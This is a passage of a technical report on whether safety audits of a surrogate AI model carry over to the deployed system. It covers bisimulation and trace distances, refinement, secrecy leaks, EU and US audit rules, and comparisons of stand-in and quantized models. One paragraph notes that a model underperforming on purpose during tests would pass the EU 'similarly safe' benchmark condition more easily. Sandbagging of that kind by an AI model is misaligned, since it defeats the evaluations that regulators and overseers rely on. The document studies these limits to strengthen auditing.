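Two systems can have close transcripts without having close states. In the session-routing example with one request, the trace distance is 0, but after the greeting the deployed system complies with probability 1 or 0 and the surrogate with probability ½. The states therefore match only if ε is at least ½, which gives a bound of at least 0.75 for the two steps from the opening to the answer. Bian and Abate use a chain of this shape to show that the converse of their theorem fails. An auditor who finds that S and D are ε-bisimilar only for large ε therefore can't conclude that their transcripts differ.

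Some researchers use a simpler definition of closeness that follows exact bisimulation more literally. It uses "closed" sets, which contain every partner of each of their members, instead of classes of matched states. Two matched states' probabilities of moving into a closed set may differ by up to ε.

Bian and Abate show that this definition is too weak. In an example similar to theirs, there are 1,001 states numbered from 0 to 1,000, and state i leads to compliance with probability i/1,000 and otherwise to refusal. Neighbouring states differ by only 0.001, so with ε = 0.001 we may pair each state with the next. A closed set that contains one of these states must then contain its neighbours, their neighbours, and eventually all 1,001. Suppose S always moves to state 0 and D always moves to state 1,000. Each moves into the whole set with probability 1, so S and D pass the simpler definition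 even though S always refuses, D always complies, and neither visits the 999 states in between.

ε-bisimulation detects this because its definition compares every set of states, closed or not. D moves to state 1,000 with probability 1, but S never moves to that state or its partner, state 999.

### Chains of surrogates

The same drift can happen across a series of audited versions, because closeness is not transitive. If S and an intermediate system M are ε₁-bisimilar, and M and D are ε₂-bisimilar, then S and D are (ε₁ + ε₂)-bisimilar but may be no closer. Spork and colleagues describe a chain of n + 1 states in which each is within 1/n of the next, but the first and last behave in opposite ways.

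Trace distances add up in the same way. Suppose a provider updates its model every month, and each version has a trace distance of at most 0.03 from the previous one. After a year, the bound on the distance from the audited version is 0.36. The changes may partly cancel out, but the auditor can't assume this. Comparing each new version directly with the audited one is better, because it replaces the sum of twelve bounds with one measured distance.

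Sorting states into separate groups, as exact bisimulation does, makes approximate equivalence transitive. This is convenient for merging similar states into a smaller model. But Spork and colleagues find that under such definitions, one of two exactly bisimilar systems may count as close to a third system while the other does not. Deciding whether two systems are close in this sense is also NP-complete, so computer scientists expect it to be impractical for large systems.

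### Distances that weigh each difference

ε-bisimulation classifies two states as either matching or not. The bisimilarity distance gives each pair of states a number d(s, t) between 0 and 1, which depends on how likely their differences are to appear and how much those differences matter later.

The definition uses the Kantorovich distance K, which comes from the mathematics of transport. K measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the probabilities of s's next states into those of t's. Moving an amount m of probability from state x to state y adds m × d(x, y) to the total, and K is the smallest possible total. For example, suppose s moves to x with probability 0.6 and to y with probability 0.4, while t moves to each with probability 0.5. If d(x, y) = 0.2, the smallest total comes from moving 0.1 of probability from x to y, so K = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total variation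 distance would be 0.1, because it treats x and y as completely different.

For labelled Markov chains, set d(s, t) = 1 if the labels of s and t differ. Otherwise, set

d(s, t) = K(next states of s, next states of t).

Since K depends on d, d appears on both sides of the equation. A solution is called a fixed point, because applying the rule to it changes nothing. The bisimilarity distance is the smallest fixed point. One can approach it by starting with d = 0 for every pair of states and applying the rule repeatedly. Two states have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

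In the session-routing example, "comply" and "refuse" have different labels, so the distance between them is 1. After the greeting, the surrogate has an even chance of each. Changing those chances to certain compliance or certain refusal means moving ½ of the probability across a distance of 1, so the surrogate's state is ½ away from either. The starting states are therefore also ½ apart. Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, notes that the bisimilarity distance is never smaller than the total variation distance between the traces. It is therefore a safe upper bound, though a loose one here, since the trace distance is 0.

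Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea to systems that take inputs and earn a reward r between 0 and 1 at each step. In an audit, the reward could be a harm score. With the weights they suggest as natural, the distance is the smallest solution of

d(s, t) = max over inputs a of [(1 − γ) × |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × K(next states of s after a, next states of t after a)],

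where γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step.

Let V(s) be the highest expected total of discounted harm scores that a tester can get starting from s, if the tester sees the state before choosing each input. Ferns and colleagues prove that

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, totals can range from 0 to 100, and at a distance of 0.001 the totals for S and D can differ by at most 0.1. If the worst total a tester could get from S is 2, the worst from D is at most 2.1.

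Ferns and colleagues also tried a version that treats any two states that aren't bisimilar as completely different when it compares next states. It ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. But when they used it to merge similar states in a small grid world with a high γ, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as the permitted distance grew. The transport version merged them more gradually.

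### What discounting hides

With a discount factor of 0.99, a difference at step 1,000 has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Suppose S and D match for the first 1,000 steps, after which S does no harm and D does as much harm as possible at every step. The distance between them is still only about 0.00004. If an auditor reported only this number, a serious difference late in a long agent session would look negligible.

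Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2023), in *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL*, make the same objection with an example from cryptography. Suppose an attacker can break a protocol after n steps, where n is the key length. Discounting multiplies the attack's weight by a fixed factor below 1 at every step, so the weight becomes negligible as n grows. The distance between a secure protocol and one that an attacker can break quickly is then negligible too.

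Bartoletti and colleagues instead fix a horizon of n steps and a tolerance δ, and ignore everything after the horizon. They compare a real combination padlock with an ideal one that nobody can open by guessing. The two are close for a limited number of guesses, although someone who keeps guessing will eventually open the real one. They prove that findings about one system carry over to the other up to the horizon if one loosens the probability thresholds by an error proportional to n × δ. This includes findings about what is still likely at a given point in a run, such as "after any opening, a stop command works within ten steps with probability at least 0.99".

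For systems with rewards, discounting does have the advantage of guaranteeing that the equation for d has exactly one solution, which is finite. Without discounting, there may be infinitely many solutions. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, October 2026) defines undiscounted distances using a game much like the bisimulation game. In each round, the attacker picks one of the two systems and gives it an input. The defender picks an input for the other system and decides how to link their random draws. The attacker then scores the difference between the two rewards. The distance is the expected total score when both play optimally, which is the smallest solution of the corresponding equation. This distance is an upper bound on the difference between the systems' best total rewards, provided that these totals are finite.

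An undiscounted distance can be infinite. This is sometimes correct, because if D does slightly more harm than S at every step forever, the total gap has no limit. But Zurek and colleagues also describe a system in which every state can reach every other, yet any two different states are infinitely far apart. In that system, the attacker can keep switching sides, which prevents the defender from ever getting the two copies into the same state.

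If the attacker must always play in the same system, the distance is finite in more cases, but it bounds only how far that system's total can exceed the other's. This is the bound an auditor needs for harm scores, with D as the attacker's system and S as the defender's. The theory covers only finite sets of states and inputs, and the paper's computations use randomly generated examples.

### Rare harms: additive and multiplicative bounds

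A trace distance limits the additive difference between two probabilities, which is little help with rare harms. Suppose an audit finds that S causes harm in one session in 10,000, a rate of 0.0001, and that the trace distance between S and D is 0.01. D may be no worse than S, but its rate could be as high as 0.0101, about 100 times the audited rate. On a service with a million sessions a day, this would mean 10,100 harmful sessions a day instead of 100.

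To guarantee that D's rate is at most double the audited one, the distance must be at most 0.0001. For sessions of 100 steps, Bian and Abate's bound guarantees this only if ε is about 0.000001 or less. Measuring such a small distance reliably from samples would take many thousands of runs of D, since even a thousand runs give an observer an advantage of at most 0.1 in telling D from the surrogate. With that many runs, the auditor could look for D's harmful sessions directly instead of relying on a surrogate.

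A multiplicative bound limits the ratio of the probabilities instead:

P_D(E) ≤ c × P_S(E) for every set E of traces.

If c = 2 and the audited rate is 0.0001, the deployed rate is at most 0.0002. Differential privacy, a widely used standard for publishing statistics about people, relies on bounds of the same form.

Multiplicative bounds also grow with the length of a run. Suppose that after every possible history, D gives each next event at most c times the probability that S gives it. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its successive events, so D gives a trace of k steps at most cᵏ times the probability that S gives it. The table compares the two approaches for an audited rate of 0.0001.

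| Steps | Highest deployed rate if each step may differ by 0.001 | Highest deployed rate if each step may differ by a factor of 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.000101 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.000111 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.000272 |

The multiplicative results are much better because their assumption is much stronger. If the ratio at a step is at most 1.001, the difference is at most 0.001. But a difference of 0.001 allows D to do something once in a thousand steps that S never does, and then no value of c is large enough. Services often exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. If D excludes fewer tokens than S, there may be no multiplicative bound at all, even though the models are nearly the same.

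Even without such a cut-off, the ratios can quickly become very large. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiation. If compression shifts each score by at most 0.1, each probability changes by a factor of at most e⁰·², or about 1.22. Over 100 tokens, the bound becomes e²⁰, or almost 500 million. The true ratio will be far smaller for most texts because the shifts partly cancel, but a guarantee has to hold for every text.

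The evidence is also hard to collect. If S produces a harmful event once in 10,000 sessions, an auditor who runs 10,000 sessions can expect to see it about once, which is far too few times to estimate a ratio. An auditor who can read both models' token probabilities can calculate the ratio directly for particular texts, but there are too many possible texts to check them all.

A compromise is to allow both a factor and a small addition:

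P_D(E) ≤ c × P_S(E) + δ.

With c = 1.2 and δ = 0.00001, if the audited rate is 0.0001, the deployed rate is at most 0.00013. The δ term covers events that S never produces, but it must be well below the audited rate for the bound to be useful.

### Average and worst-case closeness

The step-by-step bounds require S and D to be close after every history. Auditors usually measure an average over sample texts, which is weaker evidence. Suppose S and D have the same next-token probabilities after 99.9% of the texts and completely different ones after the rest. The average difference is 0.001, but ε would have to be 1.

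An average can still give a valid bound for a fixed group of users. If we average the difference between the next-token probabilities at each step over the texts that S itself has produced in conversations with those users, the trace distance for those conversations is at most the sum of the averages. If every average is 0.001, the distance over 100 steps is at most 0.1.

This bound does not apply to averages over other texts, such as encyclopedia articles. It also offers no protection against an attacker, who can search for one text where S and D differ and use it every time.

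Worst cases can matter even without an attacker. Ferns and colleagues also study merging similar states to make a smaller model, which could serve as a surrogate. Their bound on the error at a given state has two parts. One is the average distance from that state to the states merged with it. The other is the largest such average anywhere in the system, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. The largest average counts this much because a run that starts in a well-matched state can later reach a badly matched one.

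### Computing and estimating the distance

Trace equivalence is quick to decide for fully known systems, but Kiefer proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of finite chains, whether the trace distance is greater than a given threshold. The proof uses machines that read a word and accept it with some probability. From any such machine, Kiefer constructs two chains whose distance is above a certain threshold exactly when the machine accepts some word with probability greater than ½. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether such a word exists, so none can solve the distance problem either.

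An algorithm can still approximate the distance as closely as one likes. Thresholds therefore cause trouble only when the distance may exactly equal the threshold, a case an auditor can usually ignore. High precision is a more serious problem, because approximating the distance to a given number of digits is #P-hard, even for chains whose runs all have a limited length. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

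Auditors rarely need to know the distance to many digits, and Kiefer gives a practical way to estimate it by sampling when runs have limited length. The auditor draws traces from both systems and works out which system is more likely to produce each trace. If the systems are far apart, the more likely system will usually be the one that produced the trace, and the share of exceptions gives an estimate of the distance. By Kiefer's formula, about 88,000 traces from each system are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This can also work for two open language models and a fixed set of prompts, because an auditor can compute the probability of any text under each model. For the rare harm in the earlier example, an auditor would need a precision of about 0.0001, which takes about 880 million traces from each system.

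Another way around the hardness is to compute an upper bound. Polynomial-time algorithms can compute both the bisimilarity distance and the largest ε-bisimulation of known finite chains. But Bian and Abate give a running time proportional to n⁷ for n states, so even a thousand states could take on the order of 10²¹ operations.

Auditors of closed models have only samples. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2016) proves that no statistical procedure can reliably estimate the total variation distance over runs of unlimited length from samples alone. The argument amounts to comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability ½ + τ. The distance is 0 if τ is 0, but it is 1 if τ is even slightly above 0, because the proportion of heads eventually reveals the bias. Any procedure has to stop after some number of tosses, and it will miss a small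 enough bias.

Limiting the length of the runs removes this obstacle, but language models present another. Almost no long transcript appears twice in a sample, so the auditor can't estimate each transcript's probability by counting.

Daca and colleagues show that an observer can estimate the largest difference between two systems in the probability of any single trace, even without a limit on length. This measure is not very useful for comparing language models. Each long transcript has a tiny probability, so the largest difference could be close to 0 even for two models that never give the same answer. Estimating a distance based on bisimulation would require replay as well as samples of whole runs.

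Samples are more useful if the auditor restricts the claims in advance. Daca and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate the largest difference over all claims that an automaton of a fixed size can check. Their method tries every such automaton, so it is practical only for the smallest sizes. An auditor could instead write a short list of rules, such as the payment rules that Alamdari and colleagues check in agents' logs, and estimate how often S and D break each one. The result would cover only those rules, but the number of runs needed would no longer depend on how many different transcripts the systems can produce.

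## Relations that run one way or cover a single claim

Many oversight claims are that a system never does some forbidden thing, such as deleting a customer's files. An auditor can check such a claim using refinement, which is weaker than equivalence and requires only that the surrogate S can do everything the deployed system D can do. If S never deletes a file, then D never does either.

### Refinement and its direction

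D refines S if every trace of D is also a trace of S:

T(D) ⊆ T(S).

If every trace of D is also a trace of S, then any claim about single runs that holds for all traces of S also holds for all traces of D. Such claims include simple prohibitions and rules about order, such as paying out only after a correct PIN.

The direction is easy to get wrong. Take two coding agents:

Narrow = read.(edit + ask)

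Wide = read.(edit + ask + delete)

Narrow refines Wide. If the product is Narrow and the auditor examines Wide, the auditor finds that Wide can delete files and so can't clear the product, even though it is harmless. If the product is Wide and the auditor examines Narrow, perhaps because the sandbox has no delete tool, the auditor finds nothing wrong, even though the product can delete files.

| | S has the forbidden behaviour | S is free of it |
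|---|---|---|
| D refines S (S can do at least as much as D) | D may or may not have it | D is free of it |
| S refines D (S can do at most as much as D) | D has it too | D may or may not have it |

Auditors can therefore use a surrogate that can do more than the product to rule out faults in the product, but if the surrogate can do less, they can use it only to find faults.

Simulation is the state-by-state version of refinement. It is defined like bisimulation, but in one direction only. S must be able to match every step of D and end in a matched state, but D need not match the steps of S. If S simulates D, then D refines S, because S can copy any run of D step by step.

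The converse fails for the session-routing example, S = a.(b.c + b.d) and D = a.b.c + a.b.d. S and D have the same traces, so each refines the other. S simulates D, because after the greeting S can still follow whichever branch D has taken, but D cannot simulate S, because D commits to a branch before the request arrives. The difference matters if users can branch a session, because an auditor who examined D and deployed S would wrongly conclude that all branches agree.

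Neither relation covers what a system has to do. An agent that hangs on startup has only the empty trace, so it refines every other agent, but it ignores every stop command. To carry over a finding that "stop" always works, the auditor must also compare refusals. After any given trace, S must be able to refuse whatever D can refuse.

### Surrogates that can do more than the product

Testing can rarely show that D refines S, since the auditor would have to see every trace of D, but sometimes the way D is built guarantees it. If D is a model plus a filter that can only end a session early, the model without the filter has all of D's traces and usually more. But a safeguard that passes flagged requests to another model, as Anthropic's does for its Fable models, adds the other model's behaviour to the product, so the surrogate has to include that model too.

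An auditor who doesn't know how a service routes requests can build a surrogate that leaves the choice of model open at every request. Any routing rule the provider might use, now or later, gives a refinement of this surrogate. In the ten-request version of the session-routing example, the deployed system complies with all ten requests with probability ½, and the surrogate that flips a fresh coin each time does so with probability 1/1024. With the choice left open, the highest possible probability of complying with all ten is 1, because the complying model might answer every time. That overstates the risk by a factor of two, whereas the fresh coin understates it by a factor of 512. To use the open-choice surrogate, the auditor would have to test each model on conversations that another model began, as well as on its own.

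A one-sided relation can produce false alarms. Suppose that a model without safeguards helps with 200 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the product built on it helps with 5. An audit of the bare model cannot clear the product, and a regulator who relied on it might hold back something fairly safe. In the extreme case, the surrogate can do anything at all, so every product refines it and auditing it cannot clear any of them. The audit of the bare model is still useful because, if that model really cannot help with the other 800 requests, the auditor has only 200 left to try on the product.

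"Can" and "cannot" are awkward words for language models, which usually give every string of tokens some probability. A one-sided relation between probabilities would be more useful, but the obvious one collapses. Suppose that

P_D(E) ≤ P_S(E) for every set E of traces.

The same rule applies to the set of all traces outside E, so 1 − P_D(E) ≤ 1 − P_S(E), which means P_D(E) ≥ P_S(E). The probabilities are then equal for every E, and the two systems are trace equivalent. If D is less likely than S to do harm, it must be more likely to do something else. A one-sided relation between probabilities can therefore hold only for a specified list of harmful events.

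### How refinement can lose a secret

Refinement preserves claims that someone could check one run at a time. Secrecy can't be checked this way, because whether a reply reveals a secret depends on what the system would have replied if the secret had been different.

Suppose a company tells its chatbot in confidence whether a merger is going ahead. Users see only a greeting, either "Hello" or "Hi". The surrogate may use either greeting whether or not the merger is on. The deployed system says "Hello" if the merger is on and "Hi" if it is off.

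| Run | Surrogate | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Merger on, "Hello" | Possible | Possible |
| Merger on, "Hi" | Possible | Impossible |
| Merger off, "Hello" | Possible | Impossible |
| Merger off, "Hi" | Possible | Possible |

Both runs of the deployed system are also runs of the surrogate, so D refines S. The surrogate can say "Hello" whether or not the merger is on, but the deployed system says it only when the merger is on, so its greeting reveals the secret. The leak comes from the runs that D lacks, so no list of forbidden transcripts could detect it. Requiring S to simulate D wouldn't rule out the leak either, since S already does so in this example.

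Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named claims of this kind hyperproperties in 2008. An ordinary claim about runs is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if its whole set of traces is one of those sets. Here, the permitted sets are those in which every run has a counterpart with the other secret and the same greeting. The surrogate's four runs form such a set, but the deployed system's two do not. A claim about an average is also a hyperproperty. For example, a product that has all the surrogate's runs except the fastest refines the surrogate but has a longer average response time.

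Two systems with equal sets of traces satisfy the same hyperproperties, so the problem affects only the one-sided relation. Refinement does preserve some hyperproperties, namely those for which removing runs from a permitted set always leaves a permitted set. One example is the rule that all runs with the same public input show the same greeting, whatever the secret, since removing runs cannot create a pair with different greetings. An auditor could require S to meet this stricter rule, but the surrogate in the example would fail it even though it does not leak the secret, and so would almost any model that samples its words at random.

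The example also depends on S leaving the choice of greeting open. If S instead picks the greeting by a fair coin flip and D has the same trace probabilities as S for each secret, D cannot leak. Approximate equality limits the leak. Suppose S reveals nothing, and for each secret the total variation distance between S and D is at most d. D's behaviour under one secret is then within 2d of its behaviour under the other. If the secrets are equally likely, someone who sees one session guesses the secret correctly with probability at most ½ + d. In the merger example, d is ½, so the limit is 1, and users of the deployed system do guess correctly every time.

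### Evidence for a single decision

An auditor may have only one decision to make, such as whether to approve a release. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a test for whether the available evidence settles it. Put all the systems that would produce the same evidence in one group. The evidence settles the decision if, within each group, all the systems call for the same decision. If E(x) is the evidence from system x and A(x) is the right decision about it, the condition is that

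E(x) = E(y) implies A(x) = A(y)

for all systems x and y under consideration. This is the same as saying that some rule turns the evidence into the right decision every time. If a group is mixed, no such rule exists, and further analysis of the same evidence won't produce one. Any score or confidence interval calculated from E is the same for x and y, because E is. The auditor needs new evidence, or a reason to exclude one of the two systems.

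In the session-routing example, suppose the evidence is the probabilities of all one-request transcripts, which are the same for S and D. This evidence settles whether a system complies with a single request in more than 60% of sessions, but not whether it complies with ten requests in a row in more than 1% of sessions, because S does so in about 0.1% and D in 50%. The test lets the surrogate differ from the product in any way that leaves the decision unchanged. The same test applies to refinement. If we know that D refines S and that S never deletes files, we know that D never does either. If S can delete files, the possible products include some that delete files and some that don't, so the evidence doesn't settle the question.

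Mansouri and Arai applied the test mostly to chemistry and materials science, so their numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about AI oversight. One audit used Tox21, a public collection of laboratory toxicity tests. The evidence was a compound's results on seven tests, and the decision depended on an eighth, SR-p53. When they grouped compounds by their results on the seven tests, the groups were 97.9% mixed.

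They then simulated the decisions 100 times, each time using a random half of the compounds to make a rule and the other half to try it out. Going with the majority in each group gave the wrong answer for 1.19% of compounds. A more cautious rule decided only if at least 50 known compounds had the same seven results and all agreed on the eighth; otherwise, the compound was measured directly. This reduced the errors to 0.027%, but the seven tests settled only 0.66% of cases, so the improvement came from running the eighth test on the rest. Mansouri and Arai calculate that the cautious rule is worthwhile only if one measurement costs less than about 1.2% of what a wrong decision costs.

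One exception is enough to make a group mixed, which is how a majority rule was right almost 99% of the time even though nearly all the groups were mixed. This strict standard suits an auditor looking for a rare catastrophe, but it is excessive for someone who can tolerate a few mistakes, and Mansouri and Arai also define a version that allows a small loss. Even the cautious rule offers limited protection, because fifty compounds that all agree rule out only an exception rate above 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

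Adding a different kind of evidence can decide more cases than further analysis of the same evidence. A statistical classifier that used only the seven tests decided 1.55% of compounds. With descriptions of molecular structure added, it decided 92.0%, with false decisions on 0.95%. A trusted fact can also replace a measurement. In an artificial example with a hidden quantity, adding a known relation between the hidden quantity and the measured one raised the share of cases settled from 16.1% to 97.0%, with no errors in either condition. For an AI auditor, a comparable fact would be that a product keeps no memory between sessions.

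The main difficulty in using the test on AI products is deciding which systems to consider. In Tox21, Mansouri and Arai had the results for every compound. An auditor has one product, and a product that misbehaves only after some untested input could produce the same test results. If the auditor counts every conceivable system, almost every group is mixed. Excluding some systems requires assumptions about how providers build their products, which the test cannot justify.

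### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

European guidance includes a one-way comparison between models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its chapter for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a provider skip some checks on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons.

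A model may serve as the safe reference model for a risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the full process of risk assessment and mitigation with its systemic risks found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The provider has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations. The chapter assumes this for the provider's own models, and for others if the provider has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
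- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its systemic risks unacceptable.

Another model may then count as similarly safe or safer for that risk on three further conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for this model.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
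- No known difference in the models' characteristics could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the checks it skipped. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question.

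These criteria date from July 2025. The European Commission's questions and answers on the code, last updated on 20 July 2026, mention no amendment. According to them, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and the Commission will enforce the underlying obligations with fines from 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories would be invited to sign any updated text.

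The benchmark condition resembles a one-sided version of testing equivalence. The reference model corresponds to S and the new model to D, and D must do no better than S on any test in a small class, which is the right direction for clearing D. A newer model that skipped part of the process cannot become a reference model itself, which prevents long chains of comparisons in which small differences add up from one release to the next. The weak point is an exception that lets models already on the market serve as references without a full assessment.

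A model can have a lower total benchmark score than the reference and still succeed at a dangerous task on which the reference fails. It can also be less capable but more willing to help with harmful requests, and the provider has to consider this difference only if it is known or foreseeable. Because low scores count in a model's favour under the rule, a model that underperforms when tested would pass more easily. The chapter's evaluation standards partly address this problem by requiring providers to minimise the risk of underperformance.

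For these comparisons, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines "model" as a single model version, so a provider cannot combine the best results of several. But a deployed system also includes a router, memory and account flags. The chapter's rules for full evaluations come closer to refinement, since they give evaluators access, as appropriate, to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. The chapter also requires evaluations to match the tools and surrounding software of the expected use.

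Providers apply the criteria themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results.

### NIST's proxies and the US accord

The US proxy process that Laplante and colleagues proposed in 2024 has five phases:

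1. Assess how critical the AI system is.
2. Find proxies with matching attributes.
3. Run ordinary scenarios on the proxies and the critical system to check that they are similar.
4. Write misuse cases for each proxy, in order of increasing risk.
5. Test the misuse cases on the proxies.

Their proxies for a self-driving vehicle are, in order, a robot vacuum cleaner, a robot weed killer and a robot lawn mower. One misuse case for the weed killer is a failed camera, which could lead it to spray a vegetable, an animal or a person.

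The third phase resembles testing equivalence for a chosen set of scenarios, although Laplante and colleagues set no pass mark for similarity. Testers need the proxy for scenarios they cannot run on the vehicle, so they check similarity in ordinary driving. They then apply the proxy's results for broken sensors and hacked software to the vehicle, although the comparison did not cover either. In Mansouri and Arai's terms, the group of vehicles with the same third-phase results is mixed, because two of them could react differently to a failed camera.

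The process also doesn't specify a direction. A vacuum cleaner can do far less than a vehicle, so one that never hits anything doesn't show that the vehicle will avoid collisions. Finding a fault in an obstacle-avoidance algorithm that both machines use is more informative, because it gives engineers a reason to look for the same fault in the vehicle. Laplante and colleagues accept that a proxy is unlikely to cover the critical system completely, but argue that testing the proxy is still worthwhile.

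Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports a newer US commitment, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI firms signed in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls for frontier models, including independent audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more skeptically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

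What this kind of audit can establish about a product depends on which version the auditors examine. If they test the public product with an ordinary account, they need no surrogate, though their findings may no longer hold after the next update. If they test a model without its safeguards, they may be able to use refinement to rule out some dangers in the product, though this produces false alarms. To use an earlier checkpoint, they would need a comparison like the EU's. If they examine only the company's internal controls, they can find out whether staff follow the release procedure, but they cannot infer a formal relation between S and D because they have not compared any two systems.

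## How closely distilled, compressed and stand-in models match their originals

The formal notions mostly assume complete knowledge of both systems or unlimited testing. Researchers who compare real surrogates with their originals have a finite set of prompts and a few summary measures, and how similar two models look depends heavily on which measures they choose.

How much a surrogate may differ from its original also depends on how it was made. Quantization, the usual way to compress a model, rounds its weights to fewer bits. A 4-bit copy allows each weight only sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Pruning removes neurons or connections instead. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised distillation in 2015, training small networks on a large network's full probabilities, which carry more information than its top answers. An open stand-in is not derived from the target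 model.

The crudest way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same top answer. They can agree on every answer even if one assigns it 51% probability and the other 99%. Comparing the probabilities is a finer measure, and in this example the total variation distance between the models is 0.48.

Researchers can also test which parts of the input drive an answer. They delete each sentence of the prompt in turn, leaving the others in place, and record how the probabilities change. The size and direction of the change is that sentence's attribution. Measuring attributions requires only running the model on shortened prompts, not examining its inner workings, so two models that gave the same probabilities on every possible input would also have the same attributions.

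### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement on predictions and attributions among eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their four benchmarks were BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), WinoGrande (filling in a blank), ANLI (whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). For a BoolQ prompt, they summarised a model's prediction by its log-odds,

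ℓ = log [P(true) / P(false)].

A value of 2 means the model puts 88% probability on "true" and 12% on "false", if we ignore other answers. An attribution is the change in ℓ when we remove a sentence.

For each of the 55 pairs of models, r² measures the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain. On BoolQ, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the case that matters most to outside auditors, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. Across individual pairs, r² for predictions ranged from 0.097 to 0.956. Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement on attributions, because repeated runs were consistent enough that any pair could have reached an r² of at least 0.913.

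A high r² doesn't mean that two models behave alike. If the target's log-odds are always 4 below the surrogate's, r² is 1. But on a prompt where the surrogate has log-odds of 2 and outputs "true" with 88% probability, the target has log-odds of −2 and outputs "false" with 88% probability. r² measures how well one model's log-odds would predict the other's after recalibration, and an auditor needs data from the target to recalibrate.

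The gap between predictions and attributions also depends on how one groups the prompts. Capable models mostly answer correctly, so their log-odds fall into two clusters, one for prompts whose correct answer is "true" and one for "false". A line through both clusters fits well even if the models' confidence is only weakly correlated within each. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation within each group of prompts.

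| BoolQ prompts | Median r² for predictions | Median r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true", and both models give it | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false", and both models give it | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the agreement on predictions thus came from the models agreeing on which answer was right. Agreement on attributions drops less because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so an offset shared by all the "true" prompts cancels out. Some of the drop in the bottom two rows is a statistical effect of keeping only prompts that both models get right, which narrows the range of log-odds and tends to lower r². Even so, the full-sample figures don't support the claim that models agree on answers but not on reasons.

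Models differed more in how their predictions changed under new system prompts than in the predictions themselves. When Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt on 400 ANLI questions with various alternatives, the average r² between models' predictions rose from 0.385 to 0.480. But the average r² between the changes that the new prompts caused in two models was only 0.092. The prompts were meant to improve accuracy, not safety, but an auditor who finds that a new system prompt makes an open stand-in safer should still be slow to assume that it would do the same for a closed product.

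### Quantized copies and their refusals

A quantized copy starts out much closer to its original than a stand-in does. Phones and laptops usually run 4-bit copies of chat models that developers evaluated at full precision, so the full-precision model is the surrogate for the deployed 4-bit copy. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small models with their originals.

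Kaya began with 8-bit copies, which assign almost the same probabilities to reference text as the originals. All the models always chose the most likely next token, so each gave one reply to each prompt. In a test designed to weaken refusals, the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B reproduced only 8% of the original's replies token for token. For 9.6% of prompts, a language model judged only one of the two models' replies harmful. But these differences went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies changed by only 0.7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

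With one reply per prompt, the total variation distance on each prompt is either 0 or 1. It is 1 for 92% of these prompts if the labels are full texts, because one different token early on changes the rest of the reply, but for only 9.6% if the labels are the judge's verdicts. A finding about the overall rate of harmful replies therefore carries over to the 8-bit copy much better than a finding that the model refuses one particular request.

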